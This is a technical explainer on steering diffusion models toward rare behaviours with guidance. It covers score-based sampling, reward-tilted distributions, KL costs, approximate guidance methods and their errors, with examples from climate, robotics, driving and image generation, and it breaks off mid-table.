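# Steering Diffusion Models Towards Rare Behaviours with Guidance

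## How a diffusion model samples, and what makes a behaviour rare

A diffusion model is a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples to produce new ones resembling them. It begins with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image, a robot's movement, a traffic scene or a weather map remains. Behaviours that were rare in the training data are also rare in its outputs. Guidance changes how often they appear without retraining the model. At each step, it adds a push in the direction that raises some objective, such as a measure of how close two cars are to colliding.

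People want rare outputs for different reasons. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test planners, the software that picks a car's path. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so a planner can do well on a standard benchmark and still handle an abrupt cut-in badly. In the paper's simulations, the planner with the better ordinary score also had the larger drop in score once a guided car began cutting in and braking in front of it. Climate scientists need examples of an extreme event and also its probability, which is the subject of *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026). In robotics, the aim is to find new solutions. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) looks for ways of doing a task that a trained robot hardly ever produces,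 such as flipping a cube over before grasping it. Sometimes a user just has a preference that few training examples satisfy. The planner in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) accepts a reward, a function that scores finished samples, for tasks not used in training.

### From noise to a sample

Training runs the process in the easy direction. Take a clean example x₀ and add Gaussian noise of strength σ:

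x_t = x₀ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise.

A small σ blurs the details, and a large one leaves nothing recognisable. Many models also shrink x₀ as the noise grows, which changes the constants below but not the argument. At each noise level, the noisy examples have a density p_σ, which is a smoothed copy of the data distribution. The network learns the score, ∇log p_σ(x_t), which is the gradient of the log density. At every point x_t, the score points towards places where noisy data are denser.

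What makes the score useful is its link to denoising, known as Tweedie's formula. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write it, up to notation, as

E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + σ² ∇log p_σ(x_t).

The left side is the denoised estimate, which is the average of all the clean samples that could have produced x_t, each weighted by the probability that it did. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof. The density p_σ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each possible clean sample. At x_t, the gradient of the bump centred on x₀ is the bump's height times (x₀ − x_t)/σ². Summing these gradients and dividing by p_σ(x_t) gives the score. By Bayes' rule, each bump's height divided by p_σ(x_t) is the probability that its x₀ was the origin of x_t, so the score is the average of (x₀ − x_t)/σ² under these probabilities. Multiplying by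 σ² and adding x_t gives the formula.

The same calculation shows how a network can learn the score without knowing p_σ. Since x₀ − x_t = −σz, the quantity to average is −z/σ, which is known during training because we drew z ourselves. The network takes the noisy example as input and predicts −z/σ. It cannot predict this value exactly for each example, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is exactly the score.

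When a lot of noise remains, the denoised estimate barely reflects rare values, as a toy case shows. Suppose the data is a single number, equal to +1 with probability 0.9999 and to −1 with probability 0.0001, and a noisy sample sits at x_t = −1, exactly the rare value. At σ = 1 the denoised estimate is still +0.9985, because a common value shifted by noise is a far more likely source of the observation than a rare value that noise barely moved. At σ = 0.3 the estimate is −1 to four decimal places.

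The reverse process turns random noise into a sample by following the score through falling noise levels. It starts from pure noise at the largest σ. At each step it computes the score s at the current point and updates

x ← x + h·s + √h·z,

where h is the amount by which σ² falls in that step and z is fresh noise. By Tweedie's formula the term h·s carries the point a fraction h/σ² of the way to the denoised estimate. So the sampler heads for the current estimate, goes only part of the way, adds a little randomness and estimates again. A deterministic version uses half the score term and no fresh noise. With an exact score and very small steps, Lu shows, both versions reproduce the distribution p_σ at every noise level on the way down, and so they end with the data distribution, scarce examples included in their true proportion. Guidance enters through s: it adds the gradient of the objective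 to the score and leaves the rest of the update as it was.

A real network falls further short of this ideal in some regions than in others. Lai and colleagues explain why models need many noise levels. With only a little noise, the gradient almost vanishes in the empty regions between clusters of data, so a sampler cannot cross them. A sampler that uses only high noise captures the coarse structure but no detail. Starting with high noise and finishing with low noise avoids both problems, but the learned score may still be inaccurate where there are few training samples, which is where rare behaviours are found.

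### When the sample is a behaviour

x₀ does not have to be a picture. In Diffuser, the planner of Janner and colleagues, x₀ is a table in which each column holds the state of the system and the action taken at one moment of a plan. The model denoises all the columns together, so the end of the plan takes shape at the same time as the beginning. The noise level, which falls during sampling, is easy to confuse with the time inside the plan, which is a position in the table.

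For a robot, a sample is often an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated from what the cameras currently show. The robot carries out the first part and then samples a new chunk. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made this approach widely known. For traffic, a sample can be an entire scene. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a model from the driverless-car company Waymo, represents a scene as a block of numbers indexed by road user, moment and feature. The features include position, heading, size and type, plus a flag for whether the road user is present, so that cars can enter and leave. The training scenes have 91 moments at ten per second, about nine seconds of traffic. In the climate model that Subedi and colleagues steer, one sample is a month of temperature, precipitation, humidity and wind over the whole globe.

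Behaviours tend to come in clusters, and a cluster where a distribution concentrates probability is called a mode. In an example from Chi and colleagues, a robot has to push a T-shaped block from below and can go around it on the left or the right. Their model learned both routes and followed one consistently in each attempt. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. A method that averaged the demonstrations would do worse still, because the average of a left path and a right path leads into the block. A rare mode is one to which the model gives so little probability that ordinary sampling seldom or never produces it.

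The support of a distribution is the region to which it gives positive probability. For a trained model, people use the word loosely to mean the region that the data cover. The data manifold is the thin, lower-dimensional region near which real data are assumed to lie. For example, drivable paths fill only a tiny part of the space of number tables with the right shape, because a car's position at one moment limits where it can be a tenth of a second later.

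### Three reasons why sampling does not reach a behaviour

"Rare" covers three situations, and guidance faces a different task in each.

An improbable behaviour is one that the model represents properly but gives a small probability. An example from Subedi and colleagues is a July in the Pacific Northwest whose average temperature exceeds a very high threshold. Here guidance has to make the event frequent while keeping its different versions in the right proportions. We also have to record how much guidance inflated their frequency, so that we can calculate a probability afterwards. All this assumes that the model's tail is reliable. Subedi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe the distribution the model samples from, including any errors in its score. A month with a one-in-100,000 chance in the model may therefore have a different chance in the real atmosphere.

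An under-represented behaviour works in the world but is nearly absent from the training data, and so from the learned model. In one test by Yu and colleagues, a simulated agent earns the same reward for turning 45 degrees left or right, but all the demonstrations turn right, so the trained policy collapses to right turns. The tiny probability of a left turn reflects how the demonstrations were collected, so estimating it precisely would be pointless. Guidance has to generate candidates from a region where the score was learned from few examples, and something other than the model, such as a simulator or a physical trial, has to determine which of them work.

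Image models have the same difficulty. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues found in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* that ordinary samples closely follow the density of the training images, so they too come mostly from dense regions. Mild steering towards sparse regions produced unusual images of good quality, but strong steering moved samples off the data manifold, and the shortage of training images in those regions made the problem worse.

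Yu and colleagues measure how far an action chunk lies from its nearest neighbours among the model's ordinary samples and convert that distance to a percentile. They class chunks below the 90th percentile as common, those from the 90th to the 98.5th as "frontier", and those beyond that as out of distribution. Direct sampling gave 94% common chunks, about 5% frontier and about 1% out of distribution. These shares largely follow from the cut-offs, since the percentiles come from the model's own output, but they provide a baseline for comparing guided samplers. The percentile measures how unusual a chunk is, not whether it works, so a chunk at the 99th percentile may succeed on the robot even if one at the 95th drops the object.

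A behaviour is unsupported if it lies outside anything the training data cover. Examples include a path through a wall and a feasible skill of which no part appeared in training. The stated aim of most guidance is to reweight the base distribution by the reward, which leaves a behaviour at probability zero if the base model put it there. However, a neural network returns a score at every point, even far from any training example, so strong enough guidance always produces a sample. Often that sample is an artefact, meaning it could not occur in reality. Knowledge of what is valid outside the data has to come from new data, a simulator or explicit constraints, because guidance cannot supply it.

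The line between under-represented and unsupported behaviours is less clear than the definitions suggest. Janner and colleagues trained a model only on straight paths, and it generated V-shaped paths by joining straight pieces that were mostly familiar from the training data. It could do this because the network processes only neighbouring moments of the plan at each denoising step. Over many steps, consistency between neighbours spreads until the whole path is coherent. Whether a behaviour is supported therefore depends partly on the scale at which the network compares its input with what it has learned, and a model may be able to generate a new combination of familiar moves even when it can't generate a new move.

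### The cost of waiting for a rare sample

The obvious alternative to guidance is to draw ordinary samples until the behaviour appears. If the behaviour has probability p under the base model, the expected number of occurrences among N independent samples is Np, so finding one takes 1/p draws on average.

Estimating p itself takes many more samples. The natural estimate is the number of hits divided by the number of samples, N. The number of hits has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)), so the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 1/√(Np) for small p.

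If p = 10⁻⁴, N = 10,000 draws produce one hit on average, and the relative error is about 100%. There is a 37% chance of no hits, in which case the estimate is zero. With N = 1,000,000 draws, there are about 100 hits and the relative error falls to 10%. Reducing it to 1% would take 100 million draws, because each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many draws. Each draw also has to pass through all the noise levels, so at the 200 steps that Subedi and colleagues use for their climate model, a million draws require about 200 million evaluations of the network.

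In their experiments, only two of 16 unguided runs produced any samples above the highest of three July temperature thresholds. To check their method, they drew about ten million ordinary samples as a reference. Their rarest combined event, a month both extremely hot and extremely dry, has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so even that pool would contain only about 140 examples, which leaves the reference estimate of its probability uncertain by roughly 8%.

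This arithmetic fits improbable behaviours best. For an under-represented behaviour, the obstacle may be recognising it rather than drawing enough samples. In a simulated kitchen, Yu and colleagues elicited successful sequences of subtasks that made up about 1% of the original distribution. A hundred ordinary attempts would include one on average, but somebody would have to notice that it was different and worth keeping. For an unsupported behaviour, p is zero, so no number of draws will produce it.

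## What exact guidance would do

Ordinary sampling seldom reaches a rare behaviour because it reproduces the base model's own probabilities. Guidance changes those probabilities, and most methods aim for the same new distribution. It multiplies the density of each clean sample x by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

p*(x) = p(x) e^(λr(x)) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution. The constant Z is the average of e^(λr(x)) over the base model's samples, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two samples with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the base model. If one sample's reward is higher by 1, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^λ.

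The exponential form follows from a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln(q(x)/p(x))],

where E_q is the average over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when q gives probability to a region where p gives none. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. As Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove, the tilted distribution maximises

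E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

over all distributions q. To see why, rearrange the definition of p* to get r(x) = (1/λ)[ln(p*(x)/p(x)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/λ)[ln Z − KL(q‖p*)],

where only the KL term depends on q. That term reaches its minimum, zero, when q = p*.

Without the KL penalty, if the reward were 1 for every number above zero, no model would score higher than one that always outputs 1,000. Learned rewards make the problem worse. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that neural reward models have adversarial examples, which are inputs that score highly because of flaws in the network. They also point out that most methods for fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward largely ignored the base distribution.

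### A rare mode in numbers

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A sample is a single number. The base model puts 0.999 of its probability in the Gaussian N(−3, 0.25) and 0.001 in N(3, 0.25), where 0.25 is the variance. Each mode has a standard deviation of 0.5, so practically nothing lies near zero. The reward is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left. Tilting multiplies the mass on the right by e^λ, so the rare mode's share becomes

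0.001e^λ / (0.999 + 0.001e^λ).

It reaches one half when e^λ = 999.

| λ | Share of samples in the rare mode | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| ln 999 ≈ 6.9 | 50% | 2.76 |
| 9.1 | 90% | 5.89 |
| 11.5 | 99% | 6.78 |
| no limit | 100% | 6.91 |

A scale of 3 makes the rare mode 20 times as frequent, but 98% of samples still come from the common one. Most of the change happens between scales of about 5 and 9. This range depends on how rare the mode is. A mode with probability p makes up half the samples at a scale of λ = ln((1−p)/p), which is 13.8 for one in a million. Someone who does not know how rare a behaviour is cannot work out the right scale in advance.

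Because the reward is flat on each side of zero, the rare mode keeps its shape at every λ. A sloping reward would distort it. With r(x) = x, the two modes become equally common at λ ≈ 1.15, but both also move about 0.29 to the right, more than half a standard deviation. Samples from the rare mode would over-represent its far edge.

### The push that produces the tilt

The sampler works on noisy points, so it needs the score of the tilted distribution after noise has blurred it. Add noise of strength σ to samples from p*. The density at x_t is then an integral over every clean x₀, weighting p*(x₀) by the probability that noise carries x₀ to x_t. Inserting the definition of p* and applying Bayes' rule gives

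p*_σ(x_t) = p_σ(x_t) h_t(x_t) / Z, where h_t(x) = E[e^(λr(x₀)) | x_t = x].

The function h_t averages the exponentiated reward over all the clean samples that could have produced the current noisy one. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes Z:

∇log p*_σ(x_t) = ∇log p_σ(x_t) + ∇log h_t(x_t).

Exact guidance therefore adds ∇log h_t to the score. The sum is the score that a perfect network would learn from tilted training data, so the ordinary reverse process ends in the tilted distribution, provided that it starts from the right noise. Writing Δ for the fall in σ² during a step, to keep it apart from h_t, the update is

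x ← x + Δ(s + ∇log h_t) + √Δ·z.

This construction is known in probability theory as Doob's h-transform, a way to condition a random process on where it ends. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, derive it one step at a time. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the end multiplies the probability of a step from x to x′ by the ratio of h at x′ to h at x. Over a short step, this ratio is close to the exponential of (x′ − x)·∇log h. Multiplying a Gaussian of variance Δ by that exponential shifts its mean by Δ∇log h and leaves its variance unchanged. This shift is the same push as above.

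The gradient of h_t can be useful even where the gradient of the reward is not. In the example, the reward is a step, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. But h_t(x) equals 1 + (e^λ − 1) times the probability that the clean sample lies to the right of zero, and that probability changes smoothly with x. For a noisy sample at x_t = 0, halfway between the modes, with σ = 3, the base score is −0.324, which points towards the common mode. At λ = ln 999 the guidance term is +0.324. The two must cancel because the tilted distribution has two equal modes and zero slope at the midpoint.

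Computing h_t is the hard part. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Practical methods approximate h_t, which introduces errors.

### Labels and classifiers

Suppose the goal is to generate samples with a label y, such as "cut-in" for a traffic scene. Let the factor e^(λr(x₀)) be the probability p(y | x₀) that a clean sample has the label. Then h_t(x) is p(y | x_t = x), the probability of the label given the noisy sample, and the push is ∇log p(y | x_t). This is classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021. The classifier must be trained on noisy examples because it has to classify samples that are still mostly noise.

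Guo and colleagues consider the case where the label says whether a sample belongs to a set, such as market crashes beyond some size. Their h is the probability that the current trajectory will end in the set. In the two-mode example, conditioning on the set is the limit of large λ, where every sample is to the right of zero. Any finite λ leaves some samples on the left, so a reward alone cannot enforce a strict constraint.

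Classifier-free guidance, from Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, obtains the same gradient without a classifier. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(y | x_t) = ∇log p(x_t | y) − ∇log p(x_t).

The right side is the difference between two scores, one from a network that receives the label as input and one from a network that does not. In practice, a single network usually computes both, with the label left out for some training examples.

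The same subtraction works for any reward. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, build their guidance term by subtracting the score of the original data from the score of reward-weighted data. With weights e^(λr), this difference is exactly ∇log h_t. To learn the weighted score, they multiply the denoising error on each training example by that example's weight. A large weight can make one rare example count as much as a thousand common ones, but the training set has to contain that example.

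Users often multiply the label gradient by more than one to get clearer examples of a category, but the result generally no longer matches an exact tilt. Doubling the gradient is equivalent to squaring p(y | x_t), which is the average of p(y | x₀) over clean samples. Tilting by the squared label probability would instead require squaring p(y | x₀) for each clean sample and then averaging. Jiao and colleagues find that the stronger gradient does lower the average of 1/p(y | x), compared with plain conditional sampling from the same starting noise. That average is dominated by samples with a very low label probability under the classifier, so the result is mainly about avoiding those samples and does not imply that the samples have the right proportions within the category.

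### The price of rarity

Conditioning the base model on an event of probability p multiplies the density by 1/p inside the event and by zero outside. The log ratio is then ln(1/p) for every remaining sample, so

KL(conditioned‖base) = ln(1/p).

Of all distributions that lie entirely inside the event, exact guidance would produce the one closest to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats for the rare mode in the example, and 11.2 nats for the hot and dry months of Subedi and colleagues, which have a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Making an event ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the divergence, but it multiplies the number of ordinary draws needed to see the event by ten.

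Guo and colleagues point out that exact guidance needs only one sampling run per success. But it requires h, and they train their estimate of h on unguided trajectories, so the event must occur often enough in those to provide positive examples. For very rare events, much of the computation moves from sampling to training.

The divergence also has a physical form as the total effort of the pushes. Let g = ∇log h_t. At each step, the base and guided samplers both draw from a Gaussian of variance Δ, and their means differ by Δg. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, or Δ|g|²/2. Adding up the steps and averaging over guided trajectories gives

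KL(guided paths‖base paths) = E[½ Σ Δ|∇log h_t|²].

In the limit of small steps, this follows from Girsanov's theorem, which describes how a change of drift alters the probabilities of random paths. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues state that this requires both processes to start from the same noise distribution. If they don't, the divergence between their starting distributions has to be added.

Exact guidance multiplies the probability of every complete trajectory by e^(λr(x₀))/Z, where x₀ is its endpoint. Trajectories that end at the same sample keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between paths equals the divergence between final samples. For conditioning on an event, this means

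ln(1/p) = divergence of the starting distributions + ½ E[Σ Δ|∇log h_t|²].

The starting term is zero if the starting noise is independent of the final sample, a property that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call memoryless. The total then comes entirely from the pushes, and no other set of pushes reaches the same distribution with a smaller total.

Real samplers start from a finite noise level, so the right starting distribution for rare samples still differs from the base model's. In the example at σ = 10, where the noisy rare mode is centred on 3 and the noisy common mode on −3, the difference is about 0.18 nats, which leaves 6.73 nats for the pushes. At σ = 80 the difference is only 0.003 nats.

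If the final sample depends strongly on the starting noise, the sampler misses the tilted distribution even with exact guidance. Guo and colleagues show that the exact process must draw its starting noise with extra weight on the points where h is large. With ordinary starting noise, each starting point keeps its original probability, even if it is unlikely to lead to a rewarded sample. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) also notes that, for this reason, maximising reward with a KL penalty on the paths gives the tilted distribution for every reward only if the starting noise and final sample are independent. For a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the error and find that the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large.

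Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe the extreme case of a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Each starting point then leads to one fixed sample, so fine-tuning the sampler on the KL-penalised objective changes nothing. Deterministic sampling can still produce the tilt if it uses h_t from the stochastic process, as Dandapanthula and Boffi do, and applies half the push.

### Why exact tilting only reweights

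The tilted density is the base density multiplied by e^(λr(x))/Z. This factor is finite when the reward is finite, so the tilted density is zero wherever the base density is zero. The same holds for whole trajectories, so exact guidance can make an improbable trajectory common but can't create one that the base model would never produce.

Soft best-of-N sampling shows the limit more concretely. A user draws N ordinary samples and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves for language models that, with a bounded reward, the distribution of the chosen sample approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. The paper also extends the selection method to diffusion models. Exact guidance thus produces only samples that a user could have picked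 from a large enough set of unguided ones, but it avoids generating that set.

Tilting makes some of the base model's rare samples common, which can look like moving samples to new places. For a standard Gaussian base model with the reward −(x − 5)² and λ = 0.5, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formula gives a tilted distribution centred at 2.5 with half the original variance. The base model already produced values around 2.5, but only in its tail.

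One objection is that a trained diffusion model gives every behaviour positive density. Adding even a little Gaussian noise to data produces a distribution with positive density everywhere. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) used this fact to make scores learnable. A sampler that ends by adding a little Gaussian noise also has positive density everywhere. On this view, a large enough λ can make any behaviour common, including a path through a wall.

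The objection is correct for such samplers as a point about strict support. In the two-mode example, a value above 10 has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁸. If the reward were 1 for those values and 0 for all others, they would make up half of the samples at λ ≈ 108. This λ is large but finite, and it is meaningful here because the example defines the base density exactly everywhere.

There is no such assurance for a trained model, because much of its density outside the data would disappear if sampling were exact. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, without the errors from taking finite steps, a diffusion model has the same support as its data, even with some error in the learned score. The result goes back to *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds* (Pidstrigach, 2022), which gives conditions under which a model trained on faces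 reliably produces faces but may get their relative frequencies wrong. So positive density off the data manifold can be a by-product of numerical sampling that carries no information about which unseen behaviours are possible.

The mathematics of low noise explains why location and frequency come apart. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expand the log density near the data manifold at a small noise level σ:

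ln p_σ(x) = −(distance to the manifold)²/(2σ²) + ln p_data(nearest point on it) + other terms.

The remaining terms depend on the dimension, the noise level and the manifold's curvature. For a point 0.1 away from the manifold, the distance term lowers the log density by 50 at σ = 0.01 and by 5,000 at σ = 0.001. Moving along the manifold to a region 1,000 times less dense lowers the log density by only 6.9 at any noise level. With an accurate score and a moderate λ, exact guidance would therefore favour rare points on the manifold over equally rewarded points off it.

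The frequencies of samples along the manifold are much harder to learn than the manifold itself. Li and colleagues prove that samples can concentrate near the manifold even when the score error grows as the noise falls, as long as it grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering the right frequencies requires the error to shrink to zero. Tilting multiplies the learned frequencies, so their errors carry over to the tilted distribution. If training gave the rare mode a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, a scale of 6.9 would raise it to 9% of samples instead of half.

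Their theorem assumes that the data have positive density over the whole manifold, which is a generous assumption for a behaviour that the training set barely contains. The learned score is least reliable in such sparse regions. *Generative Models* (2026) adds that this is partly because the training loss gives them little weight. Tilting the model's density there is still mathematically possible, but whether the result resembles a real behaviour depends on how well the network extrapolates. In practice, guidance is limited more by the reliability of the learned score than by whether the behaviour lies strictly within the model's support.

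Language models provide a parallel, since they normally give every possible text some positive probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. At the sampling budgets used, the trained models solved some questions that the original models had not, but failed on a larger number that the original models had solved. Training mostly made existing successes more dependable. The comparison is loose, because those training methods do not perform an exact tilt, but the results suggest that an output's positive probability is a poor guide to whether reward-driven methods will find it.

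*Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (De Santi, Protopapas et al., 2026) addresses the same weakness. De Santi and colleagues argue that a model has less information about validity further from its data, so a promising low-probability mode may be invalid. They add a verifier, a function that accepts or rejects a sample, such as a program that checks the bonds in a molecule. If the verifier is perfect, their target is a uniform distribution over all valid designs, regardless of the base model's probabilities. Most real verifiers catch only some invalid designs. With these verifiers, they restore a KL penalty towards the base model, which keeps the search away from regions where the base model has almost no density, even if the verifier would accept samples there.

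## Approximate guidance gradients and their errors

Exact guidance requires h_t, the average exponentiated reward over the clean samples that a noisy sample x_t could denoise to, but a trained diffusion model does not compute it. The model's denoised estimate is only the mean of those clean samples, while h_t depends on their whole distribution. When the rewarded behaviour is rare, h_t depends mostly on the few clean samples with a high reward. Estimating h_t by sampling would require finishing the reverse process many times from x_t, at every step of every trajectory. Practical methods therefore replace h_t with an approximation that takes less compute, which changes the distribution of the generated samples.

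### Three substitutes for h_t

The method that needs the least computation applies the reward to the denoised estimate, m(x_t). The push is then λ∇r(m(x_t)), computed by differentiating through the reward and the denoising network. This approach is called diffusion posterior sampling and is popular in image restoration. It accepts any differentiable reward and needs no training, but it treats all the possible clean samples as if they equalled their average. Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) prove in *ReGuidance* that this gives the wrong guided process even when the base model is a standard Gaussian with an exact score. Their reward measures how close a sample is to an observed target. The lower bound on the divergence between the exact and approximate paths grows with the square of the target's distance from the centre, so the guaranteed error is largest for targets that the base model rarely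 produces.

The plug-in estimate draws k completions, which are clean samples from the distribution given x_t, and averages their exponentiated rewards:

ĥ_t = (1/k) Σ e^(λr(x₀ⁱ)).

The push is the gradient of log ĥ_t. *GLASS Flows* (2025) shows how to draw completions with the existing network. The method starts a second reverse process from fresh noise while keeping x_t fixed. At each inner step, x_t and the current state of the second process are two noisy versions of the same unknown clean sample. Averaging them, with more weight on the less noisy one, gives a version with less noise than either, which the network can denoise. Each completion still takes several network evaluations, so k is usually small. *GLASS Flows* recommends tuning a multiplier for the strength of the push instead of relying on the theoretical value.

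A value network shifts computation from sampling to training. Janner and colleagues trained one for their planner, Diffuser, to predict the return of a clean plan from a noisy version of it. During sampling, the gradient of this prediction guides the plan toward higher return. Each step needs only one extra network evaluation, but a new reward requires a new network.

### Too far and too narrow

A one-dimensional case shows what the substitutes do within a single mode. The base model is N(0, 1), the reward is r(x) = −(x − 3)² and λ = 1. Given a noisy sample x_t, the completions are Gaussian with mean m = x_t/(1 + σ²) and variance v = σ²/(1 + σ²). Averaging e^(λr) over them gives, apart from a term that does not depend on x_t,

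log h_t = −λ(m − 3)² / (1 + 2λv).

The exact push is the gradient of this expression. In this case the denoised estimate, the value network and the average one-sample plug-in all give the gradient of −λ(m − 3)², without the divisor. Their push is therefore three times the exact one at high noise, twice the exact one at σ = 1, and correct only at the end of sampling.

Dandapanthula and Boffi solve for the distribution that a deterministic sampler produces when it uses the one-sample plug-in. Here that distribution is Gaussian with mean 3√(πλ)·e^(−λ)·erfi(√λ) and variance e^(−2λ), where erfi is the imaginary error function, an integral of e^(u²).

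| λ | Exact mean | Exact variance | Plug-in mean | Plug-in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 3.23 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 3.84 | 0.02 |

At λ = 1 the plug-in samples lie, on average, beyond 3, where the reward is highest. They overshoot because the guidance pushes the denoised estimate towards 3, and at high noise that estimate is only a small fraction of x_t. At σ = 3, for example, x_t has to reach 30 before the estimate reaches 3. The early steps therefore carry the average noisy sample to about 6, although adding noise to the tilted distribution would leave its mean at 2. The score pulls the samples back as the noise falls, but only to a mean of 3.23.

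A sampler that adds fresh noise and takes the full push at each step retains less of this early error. The same calculation gives it a mean of 2.59, which is still too high, and a variance of 0.25, which is still too low. The deterministic sampler passes the reward's maximum whenever λ times the base variance exceeds about 0.85.

Lowering λ does not correct both the mean and the variance at once. At λ ≈ 0.44, the deterministic plug-in sampler has the correct mean of 2.0, but its variance is 0.41 instead of 0.33. Dandapanthula and Boffi also analyse a related method that evaluates the reward at the end of the unguided deterministic trajectory from x_t. In this example, it gives a mean of 2.87 and a variance of only 0.002, so the samples are nearly identical.

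People often blame reward hacking, in which samples get high rewards but look wrong, on flaws in complicated neural rewards. Here the reward is a parabola and the score is exact, so the approximation to h_t is enough to cause reward hacking.

Drawing more completions helps, but only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward, going from one completion to k moves each final sample by at most a constant times √(log k). The completions with the highest rewards dominate an average of exponentials, and the largest of k Gaussian draws also grows as √(log k). Doubling the distance that the bound allows with 8 completions would require 8⁴ = 4,096 completions.

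### Damping the push

Since the missing divisor has a simple form, it is easy to restore. For a Gaussian base model with variance s² in every direction, Dandapanthula and Boffi replace λ at noise level σ by

λ_σ = λ / (1 + 2λv), where v = s²σ²/(s² + σ²).

With a quadratic reward, this schedule turns the one-sample plug-in into exact guidance without extra computation. In the example, the scale starts near 1/3, reaches 1/2 at σ = 1 and ends at 1. A real data distribution has no single s, so users have to tune it, with s = 0 meaning no damping. In two-dimensional tests with correlated, unequal or off-centre modes, damping restored a spread like that of the tilted distribution, but the correction was only partial with a two-peaked reward.

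The larger test used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the average amount of blue minus the red and green. Undamped guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight uniformly blue and lost both the artist and the candles, while damped guidance made it very blue but kept them. Another reward measured the brightness inside a circle relative to the rest of the image, and undamped guidance raised it by removing the welder the prompt asked for. With ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, undamped guidance dropped details the prompt required, such as an archaeologist's brush.

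These comparisons were made by eye, with four images per setting, and the damping strength varied from prompt to prompt. The experimenters also rescaled each gradient to unit length, so the schedule no longer had the meaning it has in the Gaussian derivation. Still, the images show that damping one completion can work about as well as using eight. Generating an image took 37 to 76 seconds with eight completions and 11 to 23 seconds with one.

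### Missing a distant mode

For rare behaviours, a push that is too weak is a bigger problem than one that is too strong. The earlier two-mode example has a rare mode around 3 and a reward that steps up at zero. At x_t = 0, σ = 3 and λ ≈ 6.9, the exact push is 0.324 towards the rare mode. The first substitute gives no push because the denoised estimate is about −2.9, where the reward is flat. The plug-in gives no push either, for any k, because even if a completion lands in the rare mode, a small change in x_t leaves its reward at 1, so its gradient is zero.

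Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the corresponding result for two equally common modes whose rewards differ by R. Exact guidance reaches the higher-reward mode with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. With any finite number of completions, the plug-in sampler reaches it half the time, as often as with no guidance.

They show that best-of-n sampling, which generates n samples independently and keeps the one with the highest reward, succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In their simulation, plug-in guidance found the better mode in 50.2% of runs, while best-of-eight sampling found it in 99.6%.

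That success rate depends on both modes being common. If the better mode has probability p and guidance does not change p, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, a 50% chance of success requires 693 samples, the same number as without guidance.

A step is an extreme case, since most practical rewards have slopes. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump, plug-in guidance shifted samples towards the better of the two equal modes. Plug-in guidance is still weak when the modes are far apart. Once x_t is closer to one mode, nearly all completions end there, so the other mode contributes almost nothing to the average plug-in push. Exact guidance instead weights each mode by its probability given x_t times its average exponentiated reward, so a mode with a probability of 0.001 and an exponentiated reward of 1,000 counts about as much as the common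 mode.

A second FLUX.1 experiment compared the methods on an image of a diner. The reward came from asking a vision-language model whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Each method's score is the average probability that this model assigned to "yes" over 20 images.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
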